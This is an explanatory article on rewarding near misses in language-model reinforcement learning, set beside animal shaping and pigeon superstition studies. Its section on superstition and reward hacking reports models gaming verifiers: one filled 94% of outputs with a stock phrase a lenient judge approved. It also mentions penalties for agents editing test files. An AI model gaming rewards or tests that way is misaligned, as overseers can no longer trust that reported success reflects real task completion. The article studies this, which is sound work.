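# Rewarding near misses in language model reinforcement learning and the risk of superstitious behavior

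## What is a near miss, and what makes a habit superstitious?

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a language model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and an update to the language model's parameters makes high-scoring answers more likely. It comes after pre-training, in which the model learns to predict text, and developers use it mainly for mathematics, programming and other work with checkable results. They can reward only full success, or they can also reward a near miss, which is an output that falls short of the intended result but resembles it or contains part of it.

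One problem in the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, is to find how many ordered pairs of integers x and y, both between −100 and 100, satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs and the second for 51, which makes 118. But the pair (0, 0) makes both factors zero, so this sum counts it twice, and the correct answer is 117. A model that answers 118 has done nearly all of the mathematics, but it receives zero under the all-or-nothing reward that is typical for such problems. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on this problem with a reward of 0.6 for 118 and 1 for 117.

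Rewarding 118 strengthens the factorization, which the model needs, but it also strengthens everything else in the rollout, including the double count.

### The training loop

In each training cycle, the trainer draws a prompt from a dataset, and the model writes several complete outputs, called rollouts. Each rollout includes a reasoning trace, the text the model writes before its final answer. Rollouts of the same prompt differ because the model draws each token (a word or a fragment of one) at random from a probability distribution.

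A verifier decides whether each rollout counts as correct. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, sorts verifiers by what they do with the output. Some compare the final answer with an answer key. Others execute the output, for instance by running a program against a set of tests. Others are language models that read the response and judge it. The verdict becomes a number called the reward.

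The last step is to update the model. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used method, the trainer compares each rollout's reward with the average for its group. The difference is the rollout's advantage. The update makes the rollout's tokens more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. Many trainers add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version.

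This cycle never shows the model a correct solution, so the update can only shift probability among things the model already writes. *Hidden States Know Where Reasoning Diverges* (2026) points out that every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. When a mostly correct rollout goes wrong at one step, the update therefore penalizes the good steps before the error as much as the error. If one rollout in a group reaches 117 and another stops at 118, a strict reward makes the second rollout's factorization less likely, even though that step was correct.

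In *Alignment Fine-Tuning*, a neuroscientist with 20 years' experience training rats and mice notes that an animal rewarded only at the end of a trial may not be able to tell which of its actions earned the food. Dog trainers avoid this problem by using a clicker to mark the moment the dog does the right thing.

### When a strict reward teaches nothing

A strict reward pays only for full success. If every rollout in a group fails, every reward is zero, the average is zero, and so is every advantage. The group gives the update nothing to work with. (If the trainer uses the penalty for straying from the starting model, that part of the update continues, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that it can by itself make the model drift or unlearn on hard prompts.)

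How often this happens depends on the chance p that a single rollout succeeds and on the number G of rollouts in the group. The probability that a group contains both successes and failures, which *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses to measure the problem, is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G.

With eight rollouts and a success rate of one half, more than 99% of groups contain both successes and failures. That share falls to under 8% at a success rate of 1 in 100, and to about 0.8% at 1 in 1,000. The model has the most to learn from hard problems, but those are also the problems on which a strict reward most often gives no learning signal.

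A model can still learn from rare successes if it trains for long enough. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small models on text puzzles where a familiar tool usually works, but switching to another is better after repeated failures. When the starting model seldom switched tools, most training runs learned to switch for all nine puzzle rules or for none. The expected number of groups in which at least one rollout would switch and win, calculated before training, predicted which of these would happen. The odds were even at about 35 such groups. When switching was so rare that no run learned it on the normal training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it with four to eight times as much training.

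If a model never succeeds at a task, training it for longer does not help. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. Under a strict reward, the model never found one. More surprisingly, methods designed to reward intermediate steps also failed. Two of these estimate a step's value from how often attempts that continue from it succeed, and since none succeeded, every step's estimated value was zero. A method meant to make rewards denser may therefore not do so in practice. Mixing suitable easier graphs into the training data did work, so a more generous reward is one remedy among several.

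### Three kinds of generosity

The most direct way to reward a near miss is to give partial credit for how much of the intended result the rollout delivers. The 0.6 for 118 is an example. *T1* (2026) provides a larger one, in which agents were trained to carry out long tasks in a command-line terminal. Many of these tasks were too hard for the model to complete, so complete successes were too rare to learn from. Each task had many separate checks, and the developers rewarded the agent according to how many its work passed.

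A process reward is given for steps along the way to the final result. *RLVP* (2026) illustrates it with four attempts to fix the same software bug, all of which fail the final test. If only the outcome counts, all four get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. The trainers add a small bonus for running the tests or making measurable progress, and a penalty for using destructive commands or editing the test files. The four attempts now get different rewards, so the model can learn from them even though none succeeded.

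A lenient verifier accepts some wrong outputs as fully correct, often without anyone intending it. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) audited four checkers for mathematical answers by giving them answers that were off by one. Three rejected all of them. The fourth accepted any number within 0.01% of the correct answer, so it rejected every off-by-one answer when the correct answer was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. For example, it would reject 118 when the correct answer was 117 but accept 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000.

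Graded credit and a lenient verifier both reward near misses, but only graded credit still favors the exact answer. Suppose four rollouts of the competition problem, whose answer is 117, end in 118, 118, 67 and 51. A strict reward gives all four an advantage of zero. If the trainer gives 0.6 for 118 and nothing for the others, the average reward is 0.3, and the two near misses each have an advantage of 0.3. If a lenient verifier accepts 118 as correct, they each have an advantage of 0.5. The two schemes differ when a rollout reaches 117. Graded credit gives it 0.4 more than a rollout ending in 118, while the lenient verifier gives both the same reward.

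### Superstition, reward hacking and plateaus

Generous rewards can go wrong in several ways that people often confuse. These failures differ in whether the behavior causes the reward and whether it helps accomplish the task.

| Behavior | Causes the reward? | Serves the task? |
|---|---|---|
| Superstitious habit | No | No |
| Reward hacking | Yes | No |
| Plateau | Yes | Yes, but only in part |

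Suppose a rollout that reaches 117 also contains an odd phrase that contributed nothing to the answer. The update raises the probability of both the phrase and the factorization. If this happens often enough, the phrase becomes a spurious habit, meaning a behavior that training has made more frequent although it does not serve the intended task. The habit is also superstitious if it never caused the reward and only happened to accompany it. Biddulph (2025), in *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, argues that much of what reasoning models write is text of this kind, which once correlated with reward and which the model does not use to reach its answer.

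Reward hacking differs from superstition because the useless behavior does earn the reward. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) defines reward hacking as improving a measured objective through its omissions or artifacts instead of improving the intended outcome. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which the verifier was a language model that tended to approve any response opening with a stock reasoning phrase. After training, 94% of the outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) deliberately creates the same situation with a verifier that rewards any output containing a chosen keyword.

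The survey distinguishes between random and systematic verifier errors. A systematic error depends on something in the output, such as its format or a keyword, so a model can learn to trigger it, which makes hacking possible. A random error depends on nothing in the output except whether it is correct, so there is no trigger to learn, and any habit that results from the verifier accepting a wrong output by chance is superstitious.

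A plateau is a better kind of failure, in which the model learns something real but then stops improving. If training has led the model to answer 118 every time, each rollout earns 0.6, the average is 0.6, and every advantage is zero, just as if all the rollouts had failed. Clay and colleagues worry about a related trap, in which a model completes a few steps that earn credit and then stops because the reward is "good enough". Gupta and Joshi use "plateau" for training in which the measured reward keeps rising while the true reward stalls. Here it means real but incomplete success, regardless of the measured reward.

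These labels apply to pieces of behavior, not whole rollouts. A rollout that ends in 118 may contain a factorization that helps solve the task and is rewarded for it, a double count that lowers the reward by 0.4, and a stray phrase that has no effect. The table omits behavior that helps with the task but earns nothing. For example, a correct factorization earns nothing under a strict reward when every rollout in its group fails, and this is the best argument for partial credit.

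It is hard to tell whether a habit produces reward or merely accompanies it, because both look alike in the training record. The natural test is to remove the behavior. Biddulph describes such a test on a model trained to approve or reject loan applications, where the reward secretly followed a simple rule, such as one based on the applicant's nationality. With its reasoning trace, the trained model followed the rule 99.5% of the time. When the researcher Andy Arditi forced it to answer immediately, it followed the rule 73.6% of the time, or 81.3% with a prompt that no longer asked for reasoning. Biddulph concludes that the reasoning mostly had no effect on the decisions and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. That may be right, but a drop of 18 to 26 points could also mean that the reasoning helped somewhat.

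In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Mallen and Shlegeris expect training to favor patterns whose behavior causes those same patterns to be selected. A habit that accompanies rewarded behavior without helping to earn the reward has no such advantage, so one would expect hacking to outlast superstition. Biddulph replies, in effect, that such a habit can persist without an advantage, because training puts no pressure on useless text if it doesn't lower the reward.

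Calling a language model's habit "superstitious" describes how the habit arose and what it fails to do, and doesn't imply that the model believes anything. The term comes from B. F. Skinner (1948), who in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* gave hungry pigeons food at fixed intervals regardless of what they did, and wrote only that a bird behaved "as if there were a causal relation". *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) reviews work by later researchers who doubt that accidental reward explains what the birds did. Even in people, superstitious habits don't always go with superstitious beliefs. *Aberrant Salience Across Levels of Processing in Positive and Negative Schizotypy* cites an experiment in which people prone to magical thinking performed about as many superstitious actions as others did, but held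 more superstitious beliefs about them.

The remaining empirical question is when rewarding near misses speeds up the learning the trainer intends and when it entrenches a spurious habit. The choice between a reward of zero and 0.6 for an answer of 118 depends on this.

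## What did shaping experiments show about rewarding approximations?

Psychologists who trained animals also had to choose between strict and generous rewards. A rat that has never seen a lever rarely presses one, so a trainer who gives food only for presses may have nothing to reward. B. F. Skinner's solution was successive approximations, also called shaping. The trainer first rewards something the animal already does that resembles the target behavior, then requires closer and closer resemblance until only the target earns a reward.

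*Previous experience with delays affects delay discounting in animal model of ADHD*, a study of how animals weigh delayed rewards, used shaping to teach thirsty rats to press a lever. The experimenters gave the rats a drop of water for coming near the lever, then for touching it, and finally for pushing it. By the third day, all of the rats pressed steadily, and their presses produced 99.2% of the water drops.

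Shaping can teach behavior that an animal almost never produces at first, because each stage only requires the next approximation to occur occasionally. Suppose a rat approaches the lever on one movement in ten, touches it on one approach in ten, and pushes it on one touch in ten. A trainer who rewards only pushes can then reward just one movement in 1,000, while a trainer who starts by rewarding approaches can reward one in ten. Once the rat stays near the lever, touches become common enough to reward, and rewarding touches then makes pushes common enough to reward.

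The trainer also has to stop rewarding the earlier approximations. If standing beside the lever still earned as much water as pushing it, the rat would have no reason to push, and training would stall. Withdrawing the reward for a response, which psychologists call extinction, also makes behavior more varied for a while. Nergaard and Holth (2020), in *A Critical Review of the Support for Variability as an Operant Dimension*, cite eight studies that found this. Some of the new variants may lie closer to the target, and the trainer can reward those next. A permanent reward of 0.6 for the answer 118 therefore leaves out half of Skinner's method, the withdrawal of earlier rewards.

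Shaping can teach a behavior that harms the learner. In *An experimental acquisition of maladaptive behavior by shaping* (1993), the experimenters trained two rats to jump onto a platform and then to stretch their noses further and further down over its edge. Eventually the rats lost their balance and fell off.

### How large should a step be?

Trainers have traditionally favored small steps. Rushall and Siedentop (1972), in *General Features of the Shaping Procedure*, a textbook chapter for sports coaches, recommend dividing a skill into many small steps so that the learner can keep earning the reward.

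Eckerman, Hienz and colleagues (1980), in *Shaping the location of a pigeon's peck*, tested how gradually a trainer needs to change what earns a reward. They gave several pigeons grain for pecking at particular places in an area ten inches wide, and moved the rewarded place back and forth across it. They varied the size of each step from 0.5 to 3 inches and the number of rewards before the next step from 25 to 400, both between birds and within the same bird. Every step size worked, and larger steps produced larger shifts in where the birds pecked. Moving on after 25 rewards worked about as well as waiting for 400.

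Moving a pigeon's pecks six inches in half-inch steps takes 4,800 rewards at 400 per step. Two three-inch steps at 25 rewards each would take 50. Four hundred rewards for pecking in one place did not entrench that approximation, since the birds still moved when the rewarded place did.

Pecking location is an easy case, though, because a pigeon that pecks mostly in one spot will sometimes miss it by a few inches. Even a large step therefore probably left some pecks within the rewarded area. If a step is so large that no response meets the new requirement, the trainer has nothing to reward, which is the problem shaping was meant to solve. The experiment is good evidence against staying long at each approximation, but weaker evidence about how large a step can be when the animal has never done anything like the next approximation.

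### Letting the animal's own behavior set the criterion

A trainer who shapes by hand has to judge when to raise the criterion. In the early 1970s the psychologist John Platt devised percentile schedules, which replace this judgment with a rule. A new response earns a reward if it ranks high enough among the animal's recent responses. *Shaping in the 21st Century* (Galbicka, 1994) is a primer on these schedules for people who want to use them outside the laboratory.

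The trainer chooses a share w of responses to reward and a number m of past responses to remember. The next response earns a reward if it beats the k-th lowest of those m, where

k = (m + 1)(1 − w).

With m = 19 and w = 0.25, k is 20 × 0.75 = 15, so a response has to beat the 15th lowest of the last 19 to be rewarded. The formula works because 19 past responses divide the scale into 20 gaps, including the one below the lowest response and the one above the highest. If the animal's behavior is not changing and no two responses tie, the next response is equally likely to fall into any of these gaps. Five of them lie above the 15th lowest response, so the chance of a reward is 5/20, which equals w.

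As the animal improves, the remembered responses improve too, and a response that would have earned food earlier no longer does. The criterion therefore rises automatically, while the share of rewarded responses stays close to w. The memory should be long enough to rank responses finely but short enough to reflect the animal's current behavior.

In *Response acquisition*, Galbicka, Kautz and Jagers (1993) used a percentile schedule to teach 30 rats to press a lever about 12 times in a row. A rat pressed the left of two levers as often as it liked, then ended the trial with one press on the right. At first, one trial in three earned a food pellet no matter how many left presses it contained, and the rats averaged about three left presses. Under the percentile schedule, the experimenters then rewarded a run of left presses only if it was closer to 12 than about two thirds of the comparable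 runs from the last 24 trials. They compared runs shorter than 12 only with other short runs, and longer runs only with other long ones. The overall chance of a pellet stayed at about one in three.

Rough arithmetic shows why this works better than waiting for runs of exactly 12. If a rat has a one in three chance of switching levers after each left press, its runs average three presses, and it makes exactly 12 on about one trial in 260. But it makes four or more on about 30% of trials. These are roughly the runs that the percentile schedule rewards, and they average six presses. If the rat's overall average rises to six, it makes exactly 12 on about one trial in 45.

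The real rats reached an average of just over ten presses in about 20 sessions, and 29 of the 30 eventually made runs near the target. By then, Galbicka and colleagues had obtained similar results with more than 100 animals.

The rats usually lost food by learning to make longer runs. As runs grew longer, the overall chance of a pellet per trial did not rise, but each trial took more time and effort. Typical rats ended up completing trials and earning pellets at about half their earlier rate. A rat could have eaten more by pressing the left lever once and switching. Only one rat drifted back to short runs, after first reaching about 12. The others kept making long runs because a longer run was more likely than a shorter one to earn food on a given trial, even though longer runs reduced the total food earned.

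GRPO resembles a percentile schedule in that it reinforces above-average rollouts whether the group as a whole did well or badly. But GRPO compares outputs sampled at the same stage of training, while a percentile schedule compares an animal's latest response with its own recent ones.

Shaping and group-based reinforcement learning both need variation to select from. One rat pressed the left lever almost exactly once per trial for about 15 sessions before its runs began to lengthen. When every remembered run matched the current one, the schedule had nothing to rank, so the program gave food at random on a third of such trials. This food gave the rat no information about what to change. Similarly, when all rollouts in a group earn the same reward, each has an advantage of zero, so the model gets no signal about which to favor.

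Galbicka and colleagues also found that, among rats that reached half the target length within the first 150 blocks of 20 trials, those with more varied runs at the outset tended to learn sooner, with a correlation of −0.51 between early variability and learning time. Early variability did not reliably predict how long a rat took to get within a quarter of the target. The samples were small, but it makes sense that variety would matter most at the start, when the rewarded runs are still unusual for the animal.

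### Habits that the reward did not teach

Some animals add useless behavior to the behavior the trainer rewards. Keller and Marian Breland, who trained animals for shows and advertising, reported in 1961 that well-trained animals sometimes slid back toward their natural ways of handling food. A raccoon that had learned to drop coins into a container began rubbing them together instead, although this delayed its meal. The Brelands called this instinctive drift.

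The trainers may have rewarded the rubbing by accident. *Algorithmic Shaping and Misbehavior in the Acquisition of Token Deposit by Rats* (Midgley, Lea and Kirby, 1989) describes a way to check this in a similar task, in which rats learned to drop ball bearings down a hole in the floor. An experimenter recorded each response that looked like a step toward the target, and a computer program decided whether to reward it, following rules meant to imitate an ordinary trainer. The program succeeded with 8 of 10 rats in the first experiment and all 5 in the second, where it took the same median number of sessions as conventional shaping.

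The rats also handled and chewed the ball bearings far more than the task required. The program's decisions showed that they did so even though the responses involved were earning less reward. Reward hacking doesn't explain the chewing well, because chewing did not earn the food. Superstition doesn't fit well either, because accidental pairing with food poorly explains a habit that persisted while its rewards declined. A natural tendency to gnaw and handle small objects is a more plausible explanation.

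An odd habit in a trained learner may come from what the learner was already inclined to do. In a language model, the obvious possible source is pre-training, and researchers can check this by comparing how often the habit appears before and after reinforcement learning.

### When anything that works earns the same reward

Shaping narrows what earns a reward. The psychologist Barry Schwartz studied the opposite arrangement, in which many different responses earn the same reward indefinitely.

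Schwartz (1980), in *Development Of Complex, Stereotyped Behavior In Pigeons*, gave 12 pigeons two keys and a five-by-five grid of lights. Pecking one key moved a light down the grid, and pecking the other moved it across. Four pecks on each key took the light from the top left corner to the bottom right and earned food, while a fifth peck on either key ended the trial without food. The eight pecks could come in any of 70 orders, all of which earned food. Yet each bird came to use one order most of the time. When the food stopped, the birds' sequences became much more varied.

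The bird earned the reward by pecking each key four times. Its preferred order didn't affect the reward, since 69 other orders would have worked as well. The preference was harmless because the bird had to peck in some order. Such a preference becomes a problem only if the task changes, or if the trainer wanted the bird to learn something more general than one sequence that works.

In *Failure To Produce Response Variability With Reinforcement*, Schwartz (1982) gave pigeons food only if their sequence differed from the one before. None produced more than a few different sequences or earned more than half of the available food, even after Schwartz had successfully trained the same birds to alternate between two specific sequences. Schwartz concluded that rewards lead animals to repeat what they have just done, even when doing so earns them less.

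Suzanne Page and Allen Neuringer disputed this in 1985. They blamed the rule that a fifth peck on either key ended the trial, which made many varied sequences fail for reasons unrelated to variety. When they dropped the rule, their pigeons earned more food. But as Nergaard and Holth point out, the pigeons' sequences did not become more varied. The proportion of different sequences was almost the same with and without the rule in one experiment, and higher with the rule in another. Page and Neuringer's explanation therefore accounts for the earlier pigeons' low food earnings better than for their repetition.

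Nergaard and Holth add another detail that weakens Schwartz's conclusion. Under the fifth-peck rule, a bird could perform its favorite sequence, make an error, and then earn food for the favorite again, so it never had to find a second sequence that worked. A bird that alternated between its favorite and an error would have earned food on half of its trials, which is consistent with the limit that Schwartz observed. On this reading, the schedule still rewarded repetition, but less often.

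Rewards can sustain variety if the procedure is strict enough. In one design, some animals must vary their sequences to earn food, while others receive food at the same rate regardless. The second group repeats itself more, so the requirement itself increases variety. Pauses also help, as in an experiment where pigeons had to produce four-peck sequences that differed from their last two. Fewer than 32% of the sequences met this requirement when the birds could peck freely, but about 75% did when the lights went out for two seconds after each peck.

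Page and Neuringer thought that the birds learned variation itself. Nergaard and Holth prefer a simpler account, in which each sequence stops earning rewards soon after it succeeds, so extinction weakens it and other sequences take its place. If they are right, the variety comes from the same source as in shaping, where the trainer repeatedly stops rewarding what the animal already does.

A lenient requirement to vary produces much less variety. In an experiment by Armando Machado, pigeons were more likely to earn food for pecking whichever of two keys they had used less. They ended up alternating between the keys, which met the requirement with almost no variety. A trainer who looked only at how evenly the birds used the keys would have considered the training a success.

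Nergaard and Holth also describe evidence that a reward affects some parts of a sequence more than others. Rats that had learned a sequence of three lever presses adjusted faster to a change in the last press than to a change in the first, so their behavior just before the reward was the most sensitive to it. GRPO doesn't give more credit to steps closer to the reward, so a useless phrase at the start of a long reasoning trace gets as much credit as the last step before the answer.

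### Does a history of reward make rules harder to find?

*Reinforcement-Induced Behavioral Stereotypy* (Schwartz, 1982) reported seven experiments with 115 undergraduates, who earned rewards by pressing two keys four times each. As with the pigeons, any of the 70 possible orders earned the reward, and the students fell into fixed sequences. When the task required variety, they developed more elaborate routines that varied only as much as necessary.

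Students whom Schwartz asked to work out the rule that decided which sequences earned a reward did not develop fixed sequences. But students who had first spent time earning rewards for sequences that worked were worse at finding rules, whether or not the rule-finding task still offered rewards.

Suppose the hidden rule is that a sequence must begin with two presses on the left key. A student whose favorite sequence begins that way earns a reward every time, but cannot learn from repeating it whether the opening, the ending or some other feature is responsible. To find out, the student has to try sequences that may fail, and someone used to collecting rewards has a reason not to do that.

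Steele, Hayes and Brownstein (1990), in *Reinforcement, stereotypy, and rule discovery*, looked for the same impairment and did not find it. They compared three groups of college students. One had first earned rewards for pressing two keys in a particular sequence, another had received rewards regardless of what they pressed, and the third had no earlier training. All three groups then solved the same number of problems in the same number of trials.

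During the earlier training, Schwartz rewarded any of 70 sequences, while Steele and colleagues required a particular one. That difference could matter, although it is hard to see why rewarding a single sequence should interfere less with later exploration than rewarding 70. So far, only one set of experiments supports the claim that generous rewards make people worse at finding rules, and an attempt to reproduce its central result failed.

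The finding that learners settle into one routine when many would work is better supported, but reward may not be the whole cause. In the experiment by Steele and colleagues, students who were rewarded regardless of their key presses repeated themselves as much as students who had to earn their rewards. Steele and colleagues suggest that people may fall into routines simply because they do the same task many times.

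## Does accidental reward create superstitions in animals and people?

The students who fell into routines were rewarded regardless of which keys they pressed, much as B. F. Skinner's pigeons in 1948 were rewarded regardless of what they did. Such rewards are called noncontingent. Skinner wanted to know whether a reward strengthens a behavior merely by following it.

Skinner kept eight pigeons at 75% of their normal weight and put each one in a cage for a few minutes a day. A clock brought a food hopper within reach for five seconds, typically every 15 seconds. Six of the birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when counting them. One bird turned counterclockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like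 pendulums, and one made brushing movements toward the floor without touching it.

Skinner's explanation was accidental pairing. Whatever the bird is doing when food appears becomes more likely, so the bird is more likely to be doing it when food next appears. Suppose a pigeon divides its time equally among five movements, and the first food arrives during a turn. If that raises turning from 20% to 30% of its time, turning is now the movement most likely to precede the next feeding, which would strengthen it again. Different birds should develop different habits, because the habit depends on which movements chance to coincide with the early feedings.

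These habits could be very persistent. After the food stopped, one bird repeated its sideways hop more than 10,000 times before it almost stopped hopping. The hopping returned when free food resumed. Skinner then withheld the food until the hopping faded again. When he restarted the food a second time, the bird began walking around the cage instead, and the hop never reappeared.

### What the pigeons were doing

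Most of Skinner's evidence was informal observation. Ingvarsson and Fernandez point out that the only numerical record in his paper is a count of one bird's steps. Later researchers recorded much more.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, gave four pigeons food regardless of what they did, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging eight seconds, over 72 to 137 daily sessions. An observer recorded what each bird did and when. The behavior fell into two classes. Interim activities, such as turning in quarter circles or flapping the wings, came soon after a feeding, before more food was due. The terminal response began later and continued until the food arrived. When food came every 12 seconds, the terminal response started six to eight seconds after the last feeding. It varied at first, but all four birds eventually pecked at the wall that held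 the feeder.

Accidental pairing explains neither class well. The interim activities rarely came just before food, so food had little chance to strengthen them. The terminal response is even harder to explain. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the feeder opening, and food followed this behavior more often than any other. Accidental pairing should have strengthened the habit, but the birds abruptly dropped it and began to peck.

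Pigeons eat by pecking, so the passage of time may have become a signal for food and triggered the same response as food. Staddon and Simmelhag thought this described most of their birds but could not explain every case.

Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, ran nine experiments, most of them with food every 15 seconds, and saw very little pecking. Their birds behaved similarly to one another. After eating, a typical bird circled away from the hopper, then returned to the hopper wall, where it stepped from side to side, bobbed its head, swung its neck and bumped its breast against the wall. This routine includes almost all the habits Skinner described as individual. He had treated turning and head swinging as the superstitions of different birds, but Timberlake and Lucas saw the same bird circle early in the interval between feedings and bob its head late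 in it. The birds still differed in style, with some scratching more and others swinging their necks more.

Timberlake and Lucas also tested accidental pairing directly. They taught two pigeons to peck the wall and two to turn in circles, then gave them food regardless of what they did. The trained behavior declined rapidly while the wall routine emerged. If accidental pairing were powerful, the trained behavior should have persisted, because it was already frequent and so would often have preceded food. The evidence is clearer for pecking than for turning, which declined but did not disappear.

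In another experiment, four birds that already had the wall routine received no food during 12 sessions and became almost motionless. They resumed the wall routine when free food returned. Skinner's hopping bird had switched to a new habit in a similar test, but that result came from only one bird.

In the most telling test, four new birds received food every 15 seconds only if they stayed away from the area around the hopper between feedings. All four still began stepping and bobbing along the hopper wall, although this lost them food. One kept doing so throughout. The other three did it less over time and mostly replaced it with movements that Timberlake and Lucas had already seen in other birds, such as circling or standing still to one side of the hopper.

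Setting and species both influenced which movements appeared. When Timberlake and Lucas moved the feeder to the middle of the floor, two of four birds walked around it with their heads down, as pigeons do when searching the ground for seeds. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe an experiment in which doves, close relatives of pigeons, behaved much like pigeons when given free food, while chickens did almost nothing but scratch and peck at the floor, as wild chickens do when they forage.

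Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent food brings out parts of an animal's natural food-seeking behavior. They could easily explain the circling, because a pigeon that has just found a seed on the ground usually moves on to look for more. They were less sure about the wall routine, which resembles the way young pigeons beg for food.

### How much of Skinner's claim survives?

Accidental pairing could give pigeons the same habit if most of them do the same thing when food arrives. Skinner noted that a hundred photographs taken two seconds after a feeding would show the birds behaving much alike. But shared behavior at feeding does not explain why birds stopped holding their heads in the feeder while food was still rewarding it, or why they took up a routine that lost them food.

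Another defense is that the later experiments did not really repeat Skinner's. Ono (1990), in *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans*, objects that they focus on behavior after it has settled. Timberlake and Lucas also suspected that Skinner mostly watched birds early in training, when their behavior may have varied more. But Timberlake and Lucas's own birds took up the wall routine within the first two sessions.

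Skinner never withdrew the claim. In a passage quoted in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Upon Further Reflection*, he says that he repeated the demonstration many times, often in lectures, and that a hungry pigeon fed every 20 seconds soon develops "a food-getting ritual of unpredictable topography", where topography means the form of the movement.

Free food at short, regular intervals makes pigeons repeat movements that do nothing to produce it. The critics accept this but dispute that the movements are unpredictable. Accidental pairing is a poor explanation of which movements pigeons repeat, although it may account for some of the differences in style between individual birds.

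### Do a few earned rewards entrench a habit?

Partial credit rewards a learner for behavior that the trainer later wants it to outgrow. Because the learner earns this credit rather than getting it for free, the closer comparison is with animals that first earn food for a particular response and then receive it whatever they do.

Allen Neuringer tested this in 1970 with pigeons new to experiments. They received food for only their first three pecks at a key, but kept pecking when food then arrived at irregular times regardless of what they did. FORRT's *Superstitious Key Pecking After Three Peck‐Produced Reinforcements*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists one repeat of the experiment, from 1989, and marks it as a success.

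If three rewards can establish a lasting habit, even a brief period of generous rewards early on looks dangerous, but pecking a key is an unusual response for a pigeon. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* describes an experiment by Brown and Jenkins in which a key lit up shortly before food arrived, and the food came whether or not the pigeon pecked. Of 70 pigeons, 68 pecked the key at some point during 160 trials. Ingvarsson and Fernandez argue that lights may also have encouraged the pecking in Neuringer's experiment, where each peck produced a flash. The flash wasn't necessary, because the birds still pecked when the replication removed it. But food seldom arrived immediately after a peck, so accidental pairing is a less convincing explanation for why the pecking persisted.

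Timberlake and Lucas suggest that once a pigeon has learned to peck a key, frequent food and a conspicuous target are enough to keep it pecking, because pecking is part of how pigeons get food. Their own pigeons, trained to peck a plain wall, soon stopped when food became free. But Ingvarsson and Fernandez cite several experiments in which pigeons that had learned to peck a key steadily for food pecked much less, often hardly at all, once the food was free.

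A better test uses a response that has nothing to do with eating. In *Effects of prior response-contingent reinforcement on superstitious behavior*, Eldridge, Pear and colleagues (1988) used a computer to track the heads of three pigeons. At first, the birds got free food every 15 seconds and mostly moved back and forth near the feeder. Each bird then had to earn food by raising its head into an invisible sphere, three centimeters wide, near the back of the chamber, which none of the birds had done before. After 13 to 40 sessions of this, the birds went back to free food for 20 to 33 sessions.

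The trained habit partly survived. After eating, the birds tended to move toward the old target, then return to the feeder and resume their usual movements there until more food arrived. Two birds did this consistently and the third less so. None had tended to move toward that spot before the training. Eldridge and colleagues suggest that moving toward the target had become the first step in a sequence that ended with food. On this view, a useless action can last because it leads into whatever the animal is doing when the reward comes.

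This is the best evidence here that earned rewards can leave a useless habit behind, although it comes from only three birds. The effect was also limited, since the old response no longer filled the whole interval and the birds' usual feeding behavior replaced it in the seconds just before food. Neuringer's three rewards produced a more dramatic effect, but with a response that pigeons readily make anyway.

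### Can pigeons tell what they caused?

Pigeons can usually distinguish their own effects from coincidence, although accidental pairing might seem to require an animal that cannot. In 1978, Peter Killeen tested this ability with a lit key that went dark either because the pigeon had pecked it or because a timer had run out. The pigeon could then earn food by pecking one side key if it had caused the change and the other if it had not. The birds chose correctly on 80 to 90% of trials. They also favored whichever answer earned more food, and they were more likely to respond that they had caused the change when their last peck had come just before it.

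Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2023), in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?*, repeated the experiment with six pigeons and several kinds of event. The birds were best at judging whether they had turned off a light and worst at judging whether they had produced food, and extra training did not remove the difference. They had no general bias toward answering that they had caused an event. They showed this bias only when that answer was on the side they already preferred.

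An animal may therefore perform a useless ritual even though it can partly tell that the ritual does nothing. If the ritual takes little effort and missing a real cause would mean losing a meal, a bias toward acting makes sense. Some rituals may also be real mistakes, since performance was weaker after food, the usual reward in superstition experiments.

### Useless button presses in people

In *Experimental Control of Superstitious Responding in Humans* (Catania and Cutts, 1963), people had two buttons. Pressing one earned a reward at irregular times, about every 30 seconds on average. Most people also pressed the other, which never earned anything.

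When someone presses the useless button and then earns a reward by pressing the useful one, the reward also closely follows the useless press and might strengthen it. Catania and Cutts tested this by adding a changeover delay, a required wait between a press on the useless button and a rewarded press on the useful one. The delay reduced or eliminated the useless presses, although some other participants developed more complex superstitions with a delay in place.

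The experiment supports accidental pairing better than Skinner's pigeons do, because adding a delay between the useless press and the reward weakened the habit. But the delay also meant that pressing the useless button postponed the next reward, which gave people a practical reason to stop. Ingvarsson and Fernandez add that changes in the rules may affect behavior in ways unrelated to reward.

This arrangement resembles language model training more closely than free food does. The people earned their rewards with a useful press but made a useless one along with it, much as a model can write an odd phrase alongside a correct factorization. GRPO has no direct counterpart to the changeover delay because it credits every part of the rollout equally.

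Lasting superstitions seem less common when rewards don't depend on behavior at all. In a 1987 experiment by Koichi Ono, which Ingvarsson and Fernandez review, 20 students could pull any of three levers while rewards arrived at fixed or variable intervals of 30 or 60 seconds. Only three students developed consistent superstitious behavior.

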